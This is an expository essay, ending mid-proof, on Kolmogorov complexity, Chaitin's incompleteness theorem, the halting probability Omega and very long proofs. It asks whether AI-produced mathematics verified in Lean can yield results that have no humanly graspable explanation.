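# Incompressible truths and computational irreducibility as limits on explanation

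## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

The whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 add up to 500,500. Anyone can confirm this with 999 additions, but the sum also has a one-line explanation. Pairing 1 with 1,000, 2 with 999 and so on gives 500 pairs that each add up to 1,001. *Gauss's Day of Reckoning* (American Scientist, 2006) retells the familiar story of the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss summing the numbers from 1 to 100 almost at once as a schoolboy. Tradition holds that he used this pairing method.

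The millionth decimal digit of π is 1, according to the University of Exeter's *Pi digits and decimal places*. Nobody knows a reason for this beyond the calculation that yields it, and no known pattern in the digits explains it. Each of the ten digits appears between 99,548 and 100,359 times in the first million places, about as often as if they had been chosen at random. According to MathWorld, it is unknown whether π is normal, meaning that in the long run every block of digits appears as often as every other block of the same length. Even a proof that π is normal would only describe how often digits appear overall, and wouldn't explain why the millionth is 1.

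Some correct results may have no explanation much shorter than the computation that produced them. Logicians, computer scientists and philosophers have all studied this possibility. It now matters in practice because AI systems produce mathematics faster than people can read it.

### Three lengths that are easy to confuse

A program for a million digits of π is short. The documentation of SymPy, a free algebra library, gives a command of fifteen characters. The command relies on the library's own code, which a fair count would include, but a self-contained program needs little more than a formula and some routines for arithmetic on large numbers. David Bailey, Peter Borwein and Simon Plouffe published one such formula in 1997. With its four fractions combined into one, it reads:

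$$\pi = \sum_{n \ge 0} 16^{-n} \cdot \frac{120n^2 + 151n + 47}{512n^4 + 1024n^3 + 712n^2 + 194n + 15}$$

A short program can run for a very long time, and its length gives almost no hint of how long. The fifteen-character SymPy command took about 7.5 seconds in 2011 to compute a million digits of pi. Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026) reports that the record calculation of 314 trillion digits took a single server nearly 110 days. Requesting 10^100 digits adds only two characters to the SymPy command, but the observable universe does not contain enough atoms to write the answer on.

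The length of a proof is another separate measure. In *Distant decimals of π*, Bertot, Rideau and Théry (2017) proved a million decimals correct inside Coq, a program that checks proofs. The first part of their work is a mathematical analysis showing that a procedure converges to π, doubling the number of correct digits each round, and bounding the rounding errors. This part stays much the same however many digits one wants. The second part is the calculation, 20 rounds of arithmetic on very large numbers, which took about two hours. Coq accepts a calculation as a single step of a proof, so the proof's text stays short even when checking it takes a long time. In a system that required every line of arithmetic to be written out, a proof by this method would be as long as the calculation, though nobody knows whether another method would give a much shorter proof.

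Programs print objects and proofs establish statements, so a program's length and a proof's length measure different things. The digit 1 has a trivial program ("print 1"), but the statement that 1 is the millionth digit of π has no short account. Wiles's *Kolmogorov Complexity vs. Computational Irreducibility* makes a related distinction between Kolmogorov complexity, the length of an object's shortest description, and computational irreducibility, the property of a process that nobody can speed up. The first million digits of π have a very short description for their size, but that description doesn't make them quick to compute.

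### The weak claim and the strong claim

Two claims often appear together in discussions of this subject. The weak claim is that some truths have no short explanation. The strong claim is that those truths include the results that AI systems find and people need.

Theorems establish versions of the weak claim for programs and proofs, which mathematicians can define exactly, but an explanation is not obviously either one. The idea behind a long proof may take only a minute to convey, and a reader may finish a short proof without understanding why its result is true.

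The dispute is over the strong claim, and one can accept the weak claim without it. The facts people care about may be unusual, unlike the millionth digit of π, which nobody needed, and whatever makes them worth knowing may also give them reasons that people can grasp. On the other side, machines already do useful things that nobody can account for. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, points to the neural networks that beat grandmasters at chess or tell cats from dogs. Anyone can run them, but no one can look at the matrices of numbers inside and say what insight about chess they contain. This is good evidence that explanations are missing, but much weaker evidence that none exist, since people may not have found them.

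The volume of new results makes the question more pressing. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 articles of new mathematics, and its models had spent an average of three hours on each, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). If the strong claim is true, people will increasingly act on results they can confirm but not understand. If it is false, the missing explanations could be found with enough effort.

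### Algorithms, Turing machines and the halting problem

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions, such as the school method of long division, that a person or machine can follow without using judgement. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing made the idea exact by describing an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine. It has an unlimited tape of cells, each holding one symbol, a head that sits over one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. The rules determine what the machine does at each step, based on its current state and the symbol under the head. It either stops or writes a symbol in the cell, moves the head and goes to the next state.

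A Turing machine is a primitive device, but it can carry out any algorithm that runs on a modern computer. The Church–Turing thesis goes further and holds that it can carry out anything we would call an algorithm. The thesis is a philosophical statement, not a theorem, because "algorithm" is an informal word, but Nesterov knows of no serious counterexample in the literature. If the thesis is true, a proof that no Turing machine can do something also shows that no future computer or AI system can do it by running a program.

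The best-known problem that no algorithm can solve in every case is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Hamkins and Nenu (2024) set out the standard proof of this in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*

1. Suppose that some procedure H always gives the right answer.
2. Build a program q that takes any program p as its input. It uses H to find out whether p would stop when given its own text as input. If H answers yes, q goes into an endless loop. If H answers no, q stops at once.
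3. Now run q on its own text. By its construction, q stops if and only if q does not stop. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

Hamkins and Nenu found neither the halting problem nor this proof in Turing's 1936 paper, although textbooks usually credit him with the argument. The machines of interest in that paper are designed to run forever. Turing did prove closely related results, including that no algorithm can decide whether a given program will ever print a given symbol. Stephen Kleene published the familiar self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit.

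The theorem still allows individual cases to be settled, and one case shows how much the three lengths can differ. A beginner could write, in a few lines, a program that tries all positive whole numbers a, b and c with every exponent n from 3 upwards, and stops if it finds aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. The program never stops, but no amount of running it would show that. Proving that it runs forever means proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years. A fully detailed version of the proof, produced by Anthropic's AI in 2026, fills 13 million lines.

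### Formal systems and Lean

Those 13 million lines are a proof in a formal system, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules whose proofs a machine can check. Nesterov gives a definition that goes back about a century to David Hilbert. A proof is a sequence of statements, each of which is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". Checking such a sequence requires no insight. Working mathematicians almost never write proofs this way, because they write for colleagues who can fill in the gaps.

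The halting problem limits what any formal system can prove. Suppose a system proved only true statements and could prove, for every program that runs forever, that it never stops. We could then decide whether a given program halts by running it while searching through all possible proofs, shortest first, until either the program stopped or we found a proof that it never would. No method can decide this for every program, so some programs run forever without the system being able to prove it. This is an extreme version of the weak claim, because these truths have no proof of any length in that system, although a stronger system may prove them.

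Computers have made formal proofs practical. Lean is the most popular tool for writing them among mathematicians. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as a programming language and proof assistant for precise definitions, statements and proofs. Its shared library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems in 2.5 million lines, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Until recently, people translated proofs into such systems by hand. A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work, while the AI system that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days.

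A machine-checked proof justifies a great deal of confidence, with two provisos. The first is that the checker itself can have bugs. Lean checks every proof with a small trusted component called the kernel. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs found in the kernel and in other checkers in 2026, after AI models had become good at finding them. Lean's developers encouraged people to write independent checkers, and there are now 36. Breitner built one that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false statement.

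The other proviso is that someone still has to read the statement the machine has checked, to confirm that it is the intended theorem. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem but are false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. About 290 of OpenAI's 722 articles came with Lean code, and in around 38 of those the code does not state the article's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

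However, nobody has to understand the proof. Benjamin Friedman, the postdoctoral researcher who wrote the Proofs and Prompts essay, believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". Lean can verify that a result is correct, but it has no test for whether a proof explains why the result holds.

### Growth and bounds

Whether a computation is feasible depends mostly on how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n. Growth is polynomial when the number of steps is at most some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. It is exponential when adding one to n multiplies the number of steps by a fixed factor, as with 2ⁿ. For n = 100, n³ is a million steps, which a computer doing a billion steps a second finishes in a thousandth of a second. The same computer would need about 40 trillion years for 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

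Whether a method takes polynomial time can depend on what counts as the size of the problem. According to The Aperiodical, a mathematics blog, one record-setting method for π needs on the order of n(log n)³ steps to compute n digits, which is polynomial in n. But the length of the question "what is the millionth digit?" depends only on how many characters it takes to write 1,000,000. Adding a zero makes the question one character longer and the work more than ten times greater, so the number of steps this method needs grows exponentially with the length of the question.

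The words "by this method" matter because a known method gives only an upper bound. It shows that something this short or this fast exists, while a lower bound is needed to show that nothing shorter or faster does. Upper bounds are usually easier to get, since one example is enough. When Math Inc., an AI company, formalized the solution of the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions, the proof was about 500,000 lines long, later pruned to about 200,000. Both figures are upper bounds. So is the 17-million-line length of an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

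A lower bound has to cover every possible program or proof, including those that nobody has thought of. Occasionally this is easy. Any method for finding the largest number in an unsorted list must look at every entry, because an entry it skipped might be the largest. More often, a step that seems necessary turns out to be avoidable. For example, a 1997 formula lets a program compute a distant hexadecimal (base 16) digit of π without computing all the digits before it, because the program can discard the part of each term that affects only earlier places. Bertot and colleagues used the formula to compute the millionth hexadecimal digit in 25 seconds. The billionth took 19 hours, so distant digits still require a lot of computation.

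People can calculate the millionth decimal digit, but nobody has proved that they need to. Most of the evidence on the strong claim has the same gap. Theorems establish lower bounds, though often for statements that logicians built for the purpose. Philosophers have tried to say what an explanation must do beyond being short. Exhaustive computation of very small programs and of chess endgames provides complete sets of facts in which to look for reasons. The newest and most direct evidence comes from what mathematicians have managed to do with AI-made proofs, and from experiments in which people try to learn from machines or judge the machines' work.

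## Why most objects have no short description

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that takes no input, prints x and then stops. A program that prints a billion ones can be short, because it needs only a loop and the number one billion, which takes 30 bits in binary. No string of n bits has a complexity much above n, since a program can contain the whole string and print it. A string is incompressible if no program that prints it is appreciably shorter than the string itself.

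Three people arrived at this idea independently in the 1960s. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, wanted a general method of prediction and based the probability of a sequence on the lengths of the programs that produce it. Andrei Kolmogorov wanted to measure the information in a single object. The usual theory of information needs a probability for every possible message, and Kolmogorov (1968), in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, first published in Russian in 1965, asked what that could mean for *War and Peace*. Nobody has a list of the possible novels and their probabilities. Gregory Chaitin, then a student in New York, proposed the same definition. The idea is named after Kolmogorov, although Kolmogorov (1968), in *Logical Basis for Information Theory and Probability Theory*, credits Solomonoff with publishing first.

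### How much the programming language matters

The same task can take a long program in one language and a short one in another. The invariance theorem limits the difference. For any two languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

$$|K_A(x) - K_B(x)| \le c$$

The proof uses an interpreter, which is a program that reads a program in another language and carries it out.

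1. Write an interpreter for B in language A, and call its length c₁.
2. Take the shortest B program for x and put the interpreter in front of it. Together they form an A program that prints x, with length K_B(x) + c₁.
3. The shortest A program for x can't be longer than this one, so K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c₁.
4. Swap the languages to get K_B(x) ≤ K_A(x) + c₂, and let c be the larger of c₁ and c₂. Neither interpreter depends on x, so c doesn't either.

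Step 2 assumes that attaching a program to an interpreter adds only a fixed number of bits, however long the program is. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, describes a language that breaks this assumption. It accepts only programs written out twice in a row. It can still run every algorithm, but every description doubles in length. The theorem holds for what theorists call optimal languages, which do not have this kind of waste.

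The theorem allows the constant to be large. For any thousand-bit string, one can design a language in which a one-bit program prints it.

Kolmogorov guessed that an object's complexity would differ between reasonable languages by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. If so, the complexity of *War and Peace* is almost the same in all of them. But he thought it meaningless to ask how much information a sequence as short as 0110 conveys about another. Vitányi objects similarly to experiments that estimate the complexity of very short strings by running many small Turing machines. The estimates are below about 20 bits, but they leave out a constant that is probably well over 100 bits.

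K is therefore a measure for long objects. For a string of a few dozen bits, the choice of language can affect K more than the string does. Similarly, the length of an explanation depends on what its readers already know. A one-line proof in a journal may rest on definitions that took them years to learn.

### The counting argument

There are fewer short programs than strings to describe. There are eight strings of three bits, but only seven shorter programs are possible: the empty one, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11. Each program prints at most one string, so at least one three-bit string has no program shorter than itself. The same holds at every length.

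To see how many strings are incompressible, count the programs that would save more than c bits on a string of n bits. These programs have fewer than n − c bits. There is one program of length 0, two of length 1, four of length 2 and so on, which makes

$$2^0 + 2^1 + \dots + 2^{n-c-1} = 2^{n-c} - 1$$

There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−c) programs shorter than n − c bits. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one n-bit string in 2^c can be shortened by more than c bits.

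For c = 10, this fraction is less than 1 in 1,024, and for c = 20 it is less than 1 in 1,048,576. These bounds do not depend on the length n, so they apply to strings of a hundred bits and of a billion. Shortening a million-bit string by 20 bits removes only 0.002 per cent of it, yet fewer than one in a million such strings can be shortened that much. The fraction that can be cut to half their length is below 1 in 2^500,000, and 2^500,000 has about 150,000 digits.

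The argument relies only on the fact that each program prints at most one string. It therefore applies to any system of descriptions with definite meanings, including those nobody has invented yet, and more intelligence or faster hardware doesn't change the result. It also rules out a compressor that shrinks every file. Mahoney (2010), in *Data Compression Explained*, notes that less than 0.4 per cent of strings can be compressed by even one byte.

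### Why nobody can compute K

Kolmogorov stated in 1965 that no general method calculates K, but gave no proof. The standard proof shows that if such a method existed, a short program could use it to print a complex string, which by definition no short program can print.

Suppose a 10,000-bit program computes K(x) for every string x. We can put it inside a second program that goes through all strings in order, shortest first, and prints the first one whose complexity is at least a million bits. The counting argument guarantees that such a string exists. The search loop might add 1,000 bits, and writing the number one million takes 20 more. The second program is then about 11,000 bits long, yet it prints a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so the first program can't exist. A longer program fails too, because we can raise the target as high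 as we like, and doubling it adds only one bit to the second program.

Chaitin (1974), in *Information-Theoretic Computational Complexity*, connects this reasoning with Berry's paradox, which concerns the smallest positive whole number that no English phrase of under a billion characters can define. That description is itself an English phrase of far fewer than a billion characters. The paradox proves nothing about English phrases, because "define" is vague, but replacing phrases with programs makes every term exact, and the contradiction then proves a theorem.

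The theorem does not rule out finding K for particular strings. But Vitányi proves a stronger version, that an algorithm which gives either the right value or no answer can find K for only finitely many strings.

### Finding a short program and failing to find one

One can still approximate K(x) from above by running every program up to about the length of x, first for one step each, then for two, then for three, and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed x and stopped. This length never increases, and it eventually reaches K(x). But there is no general way to tell when it has, because a shorter program may still be running and, by the halting problem, no general method can determine whether it will stop. No similar procedure approaches K(x) from below.

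Vitányi reports that, given a string of n bits, an algorithm can produce a list of roughly n² candidates that is certain to include a program that outputs the string and is within a fixed number of bits of the shortest. The obstacle is picking out that program, which the algorithm can't do in general.

A short program for a string proves that the string is compressible, and anyone can check it by running it, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Chaitin remembers a programming course at Columbia University in the early 1960s in which the students competed to write the shortest program for each exercise. They understood that if their best program for printing the primes had, say, 28 instructions, years of failing to find one with 27 wouldn't prove that 28 was the minimum, and they had no idea how to begin such a proof. Chaitin later proved that each formal system can establish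 high complexity only up to some bound.

Silva (2026), in *The program is still there*, built a system that searches for short programs behind number sequences. A program counted as a success only if it was shorter than the data it was given and also predicted an unseen continuation. The system succeeded on 2,383 of 3,914 sequences and missed the other 1,531. One of its successes came from Rule 30, a cellular automaton, which is a row of black and white cells that all update at each step according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. The colours of the middle cell over time look random, but the system found a 74.5-bit program that reproduced the 375 colours it had been given and correctly predicted the next 125.

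Silva also tested all 2,187 rules of a family of three-colour automata, and the system recovered programs for 1,683 of them. For the other 504, it mostly found nothing that compressed the output. Yet a single simulator can generate any sequence in the family from a rule number of about 11 bits. Someone who saw only the output and the failed search might have taken these sequences for random.

### From random strings to the things people study

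The counting argument limits the fraction of strings of a given length that can have short descriptions. It applies to a particular string only if we have reason to treat that string as a random pick from all strings of that length. We have such a reason when the string comes from coin flips, but not when it encodes a novel or a theorem. Kolmogorov's doubt about the set of "possible novels" applies here too.

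The files people keep are very unrepresentative of all possible files. Mahoney calls it "a rather remarkable fact" that most of the strings we care about, such as English text, images, software and DNA, can be compressed. In a contest described on the podcast CoRecursive, competitors try to shrink a gigabyte of Wikipedia, and the record given there is 110,793,128 bytes, about a ninth of the original. For any fixed method of decompression, fewer than one in 2^7,000,000,000 of all possible gigabyte files can be compressed that far. Text compresses so well because language has a grammar, a limited vocabulary and many stock phrases.

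Three files that look much alike show how different the cases can be.

- **The first million digits of π.** A compressor that treats the digits as random needs 415,241 bytes. But Mahoney mentions programs for π as small as 52 bytes.
- **A million coin flips.** Written as ones and zeros, they fill 125,000 bytes. The chance that any program saves more than 20 bits is below one in a million. This is excellent evidence that the file is incompressible, but it comes from knowing about the coin. The file alone couldn't provide it.
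- **The output of a cipher with a secret key.** Wagner (2001), in *Perfect compression and true randomness*, imagines a very long file made by encrypting the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on with AES, a standard cipher. Its shortest description is about 128 bits for the key plus a brief account of the method. Finding this description means breaking the cipher. Trying all the keys at a billion billion per second would take about ten trillion years.

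A result may have a short description even if nobody has found one. The hidden-key file, for example, can be described by a very short program that runs fast, but it looks like coin flips to anyone without the key.

Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that this link with cryptography is exact. They considered a version of K that counts only programs that finish within a set time, polynomial in the length of the string. This version can be computed by running every short program for the allowed time, but doing so takes exponentially long. Most of cryptography depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Liu and Pass proved that such functions exist if and only if every efficient algorithm gets the time-limited complexity wrong for a noticeable fraction of strings.

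If one-way functions exist, so do generators that stretch a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can tell from a random one. The seed and the generator together make a short description of the output, while truly random strings almost never have one. A fast method that always found the time-limited complexity would therefore tell the two apart, which no efficient test can do. Most of the paper extends this argument to algorithms that are allowed some mistakes.

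Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, though nobody has proved it. Silva shows that if they exist, every fast search method fails on almost all the strings in some family, even though each string has a short, fast program. In that case, a pattern can be impractical to find even if it would be easy to use once found.

The counting argument also shows less about truths than about strings. Short proofs are as scarce as short programs, and each one proves a single statement, so most statements have no proof much shorter than themselves. That was already clear, because a formal proof ends with the statement it proves. The worrying case is a short statement whose proofs are all enormous, and counting alone doesn't produce one.

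Incompressibility is also the wrong test for a result that a short program can compute, because K does not include running time. Kolmogorov called this a drawback of his definition, since some objects with very short programs can be recovered only by computations of "a thoroughly unreal duration". Logical depth is a separate measure that includes running time.

Counting proves that incompressible strings exist at every length and that nearly all strings are close to incompressible, but it reveals little about any particular string. Liu and Pass describe an algorithm that estimates the length of a string's shortest description by answering "n" for any string of n bits, without reading it. For a million coin flips, this answer is almost certainly right to within about 20 bits. For the digits of π or Wagner's encrypted file, it would be wrong by nearly the whole length of the string.

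## Chaitin's theorem and the claim that some truths hold for no reason

If x is the string produced by a million coin tosses, then by the counting argument K(x) is almost certainly above 999,000. But no proof from the standard axioms of mathematics can establish that bound for x or for any other specific string.

This follows from a theorem that Chaitin proved in the early 1970s. A formal system is sound if it proves only true statements. For every sound system that can express basic arithmetic, there is a number L such that the system cannot prove "K(x) is greater than L" for any string x. Yet the statement is true of all but finitely many strings, because only finitely many programs have L bits or fewer.

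### A program that searches for proofs

1. Write a program P that goes through all possible proofs in the system, shortest first. It stops at the first one that proves "K(x) is greater than L" for some particular x, and prints that x.
2. Work out how long P is. The axioms, the proof checker and the search loop take up a fixed amount of space, say 10,000 bits. Only the number L can vary, and writing it down takes about log₂ L bits. If we choose L = 20,000, that is 15 bits, so P is about 10,015 bits long.
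3. Suppose the system does prove a statement of this form. Then P eventually finds a proof, prints x and stops. Since the system is sound, K(x) really is greater than 20,000. But P has just printed x, so K(x) is at most about 10,015. This is a contradiction.
4. So the system has no such proof, and P searches forever.

P might have to search for longer than the age of the universe, but this doesn't affect the argument, because the length of a computation does not count towards the size of the program, as Coquand (2026) points out in *Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem*. Coquand had Anthropic's model Claude formalize the theorem in Agda, a proof checker. The formal version includes a procedure that turns any proof of "K(x) is greater than L" into a proof that 0 = 1. The theorem therefore requires the system to be free of contradictions, but not to be sound.

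The proof closely resembles the proof that K is uncomputable, and both come from Berry's paradox. The earlier program searched for a complex string, while P searches for a string that the system can prove is complex.

### The number Ω

Chaitin's second result concerns a single number. Suppose a computer reads its program one bit at a time, and we flip a coin whenever it asks for another bit. The computer itself determines when the program is complete, so no complete program is the beginning of a longer one. Ω is the probability that the computer eventually halts. A program p of |p| bits comes up with probability 2^(−|p|), so

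$$\Omega = \sum_{p \text{ halts}} 2^{-|p|}$$

*The Limits of Reason* (Chaitin, 2006) describes a toy computer on which only three programs halt: 110, 11100 and 11110. Its Ω is 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/32 = 3/16, or 0.0011 in binary. For a computer that can run every algorithm, Ω is a definite number between 0 and 1 whose value depends on the programming language, but no program can compute all its digits.

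The first N bits of Ω are enough to determine which programs of up to N bits halt. A computer can run all programs in parallel and keep a running total, adding 2^(−|p|) whenever a program p halts. Once the total reaches the number formed by the first N bits of Ω, it is less than 2^(−N) below Ω. If a program of N bits or fewer halted after that, it would add at least 2^(−N) and push the total above Ω, which is impossible. So any such program still running will never halt.

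On the toy computer, the first three bits give 0.001, or 1/8. The total reaches 1/8 once 110 has halted. If another program of three bits or fewer also halted, the total would be at least 1/4, which is more than 3/16.

One short program covered by Ω searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. If that program is N bits long, the first N bits of Ω would have settled the theorem. Nobody could have used them in practice, because the time this method takes grows faster than any computable function of N.

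The same method limits how much of Ω a formal system can determine. A system has N bits of axioms if the shortest program that lists its theorems is N bits long. If such a system proves the first M bits of Ω, a program of little more than N bits could search the proofs for these bits, use them to find every program of up to M bits that halts, and print the first string that none of those programs prints. That string has a complexity above M, so M can exceed N only by a fixed amount.

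The limit also applies to bits scattered along Ω. Calude and Jürgensen, in *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, derive this from the fact that Ω is incompressible. If a system could supply any number of scattered bits, we could leave them out of a description of Ω's opening digits and shorten it by almost that many bits. For one machine, Chaitin calculated that a system with N bits of axioms determines at most N + 15,328 bits of Ω.

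### Chaitin's reading

Chaitin starts from Gottfried Leibniz's idea that a theory must be simpler than the data it explains. A theory as long as its data explains nothing, since any data has a theory of that length. In Chaitin's phrase, "comprehension is compression". No theory of Ω's bits is much shorter than the bits themselves, so Chaitin calls them irreducible and says they are "true for no reason". The only way to "prove" them is to assume them as axioms.

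Chaitin concludes that mathematicians should sometimes stop looking for proofs and adopt new axioms, as physicists adopt laws that fit their observations. He doesn't mean this as an attack on reasoning or proof. In *Irreducible Complexity in Pure Mathematics*, he mentions some variant of the Riemann hypothesis and the conjecture that P ≠ NP as candidates. If P ≠ NP, some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly can't be solved quickly.

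Chaitin suggested taking the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom. Decades of numerical evidence and failed attempts to prove it had made this look reasonable, but they were not a sign that the hypothesis was irreducible. AI proved it in November 2026, long after his suggestion. Chaitin admits that it is difficult to know which facts are irreducible.

Bienvenu, Romashchenko and colleagues (2013), in *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity*, tested a literal version of the advice to add new axioms. Their method tosses a coin n times to get a string x, then adopts the axiom "the complexity of x is at least n − 1000". The chance that this axiom is false is below 2^(−1000), and if n is large enough, the old axioms can't prove it. The method is safe but nearly useless, because if it proves a statement chosen in advance with a probability greater than the accepted risk of error, the old axioms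 already prove that statement.

The reason is that the statement must then follow from the new axiom for so many different strings x that they cannot all be compressible. The old system can prove by counting that at least one of these strings is complex, so it can prove the statement without knowing which one. But this proof may be exponentially longer. Bienvenu and colleagues show that random axioms can make some proofs much shorter if two classes of problems are different, as most experts believe.

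Carefully chosen strings would be far more useful than random ones. With one such string for each length, the new axioms would prove every true statement of the form "this program never halts". But no algorithm can choose these strings, because such an algorithm could be used to solve the halting problem.

### Whether L measures the strength of a system

Chaitin explained the theorem by analogy with weight, saying that nobody can derive a twenty-pound theorem from ten pounds of axioms. On this view, L measures how much information a system contains. In *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, Raatikainen (1998) argues that it does not, because K depends on how we number the possible machines. He constructs a numbering in which L is 0 for every sound system from a very weak arithmetic up to ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. In another numbering, a system whose axioms have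 complexity 1 can prove complexities as large as one likes.

Some of the examples don't depend on these numberings, which Raatikainen agrees are bizarre. Adding complicated definitions to a system makes its axioms more complex without letting it prove anything new about the old concepts, so L stays the same. One can also add to a very weak arithmetic a finite list of true statements that certain programs never halt. With the right list, the extended system has a larger L than second-order arithmetic, which is enough for ordinary mathematics, even though the extended system "can prove hardly any mathematical results".

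Chaitin's upper bound survives this criticism. In a fixed programming language, N bits of axioms can't prove that a string has complexity greater than N plus a constant. But the smallest L that works may be much lower. Bienvenu and colleagues describe a program for which the system can't rule out any string as the output. If this program is k bits long, the system can't prove that any string has a complexity above k. The smallest L therefore depends on the length of such a program, which is a poor guide to how much mathematics the system can prove.

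The comparison with weights also fails if it refers to the complexity of the theorems themselves. Arithmetic proves n + 1 = 1 + n for every n. If n is a random number with a billion digits, this theorem has a complexity of billions of bits, far more than the axioms have.

Calude and Jürgensen tried to fix this by subtracting the length of a sentence from its complexity:

$$\delta(s) = K(s) - |s|$$

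The length of the theorem about the billion-digit number matches its complexity, so its δ is small. They argued that every sound system has a ceiling on the δ of its theorems, and that any sentence above the ceiling is too complex for the system to prove. They accept that the ceiling does not measure the system's power.

Salehi (2023), in *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability*, found a simple problem with this. Take any sentence S and form the sentence "if 0 = 1, then S". Every system proves this new sentence because the "if" part is false. It is only a few symbols longer than S and about equally complex, so its δ is nearly the same. So if some sentence is well above the ceiling, the system proves another sentence that is also above it. If no sentence is above the ceiling, δ does not distinguish provable sentences from unprovable ones.

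Salehi also recounts how Chaitin retreated in 1992 to the claim that axioms can't yield a theorem that *asserts* that a specific object is much more complex than the axioms. As Salehi notes, this just restates the original theorem. Porter (2021), in *Revisiting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, considers a more promising defence and concludes that it fails too. Porter suggests a more modest reading, in which the theorem describes a drawback of using a strong definition of randomness, namely that we can no longer certify that a particular string is random.

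### Whether the bits of Ω have reasons

In a 2006 mailing-list post, *Interpretation of Chaitin's work*, Raatikainen objects that Chaitin, in calling facts "true for no reason", confuses being unprovable in one system with being unprovable in every system. Every true statement about a bit of Ω is provable in some system, such as one that has it as an axiom. Raatikainen also rejects the explanation Chaitin sometimes gives instead, that these facts don't follow from anything simpler than themselves. Many simple and beautiful theorems also need axioms more complex than they are, and Raatikainen thinks it preposterous to say that those are true for no reason.

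Chaitin's work suggests an answer. A few axioms yield infinitely many ordinary theorems, while proving each further bit of Ω requires about one more bit of axioms. This difference is real, but it is a property of the whole sequence, so it doesn't show that each individual bit lacks a reason.

A machine designed by Solovay (1999), in *A Version of Ω for which ZFC can not Predict a Single Bit*, provides a counterexample. ZFC, if it is sound, can't determine any bit of this machine's Ω. The machine works as follows:

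1. If the input begins with 0, the machine runs the rest of it on an ordinary universal computer.
2. If the input begins with 1, the machine searches the theorems of ZFC for one that gives the value of some bit of the machine's own Ω. A standard technique allows a program to refer to its own code in this way.
3. If it finds such a theorem, it waits until the running total for Ω agrees with the stated value. It then halts on one additional input, just short enough to push Ω out of the range in which the theorem would be true.

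Any such theorem would therefore be false. Since a sound system has no false theorems, ZFC proves nothing about any bit of this Ω, and the search in step 2 never ends.

It follows that no input beginning with 1 ever halts. Half of all sequences of coin flips begin with 1, so Ω is less than one half and its first binary digit is 0. *Chaitin Ω numbers, Solovay machines, and Gödel incompleteness* (Calude, 2002) gives this kind of statement as an explicit example of a truth that ZFC can't prove. The statement is true for a good reason that takes only a few sentences to explain, but the reason assumes that ZFC is sound, which ZFC can't prove about itself.

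Calude also shows that the same number can be the Ω of different machines. ZFC can determine as many of its bits as we like when one machine defines it, but almost none when another does. So whether ZFC can prove the value of a bit depends on how we describe the number.

### How artificial Ω is

Chaitin encoded the bits of Ω in an equation with 17,000 variables and an adjustable number n. The equation has infinitely many whole-number solutions if the nth bit of Ω is 1, and finitely many if it is 0. Raatikainen (2000), in *Algorithmic Information Theory and Undecidability*, calls this equation "completely artificial" and notes that it fills about 200 pages.

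Raatikainen also argues that some natural statements are harder to prove than any fact about Ω. Suppose we add to the usual axioms of arithmetic every true statement of the form "this program never halts". The enlarged system determines every bit of Ω, but it can't prove the Paris–Harrington theorem, a fairly simple statement about patterns that must appear in large finite sets.

The Paris–Harrington theorem doesn't support the claim that some truths hold for no reason. Arithmetic alone can't explain why the theorem is true, but mathematicians can prove it by using axioms about infinite sets, and that proof provides an explanation. A defender of Chaitin could still welcome the example, since it shows that truths unprovable in arithmetic are not confined to artificial cases.

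### What follows for explanation

Even the coin-flip string's complexity has an explanation in the ordinary sense. It is above 999,000 because the string came from coin flips, which is a statistical reason rather than a proof.

Chaitin's theorem concerns lower bounds on complexity, and the results on Ω concern which programs halt. Many ordinary theorems are equivalent to statements that some program never halts, so Ω contains the answers to them, including Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a proof and a great deal of theory behind it. Ω is incompressible because it has no redundancy across all programs together, but people can still understand why some programs run forever.

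Nor would these results apply to the Riemann hypothesis if it had a machine-checked proof, since they concern truths that the formal system cannot prove. The proof might still be far too long for anyone to follow, but Chaitin's theorem does not address the lengths of proofs.

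## Short statements whose shortest proofs are very long

Chaitin's theorem is about statements that a formal system can't prove at all. Some other statements have proofs, but even the shortest is too long for anyone to write down. Such a statement can itself be short, and no computable function of a statement's length limits how long its shortest proof can be.

### No computable limit

Take a sound system that can express basic arithmetic. Suppose there were a computable function B such that every theorem of n symbols had a proof of at most B(n) symbols.

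1. Choose any program p and write out the statement "p stops". Count its symbols and call the number n.
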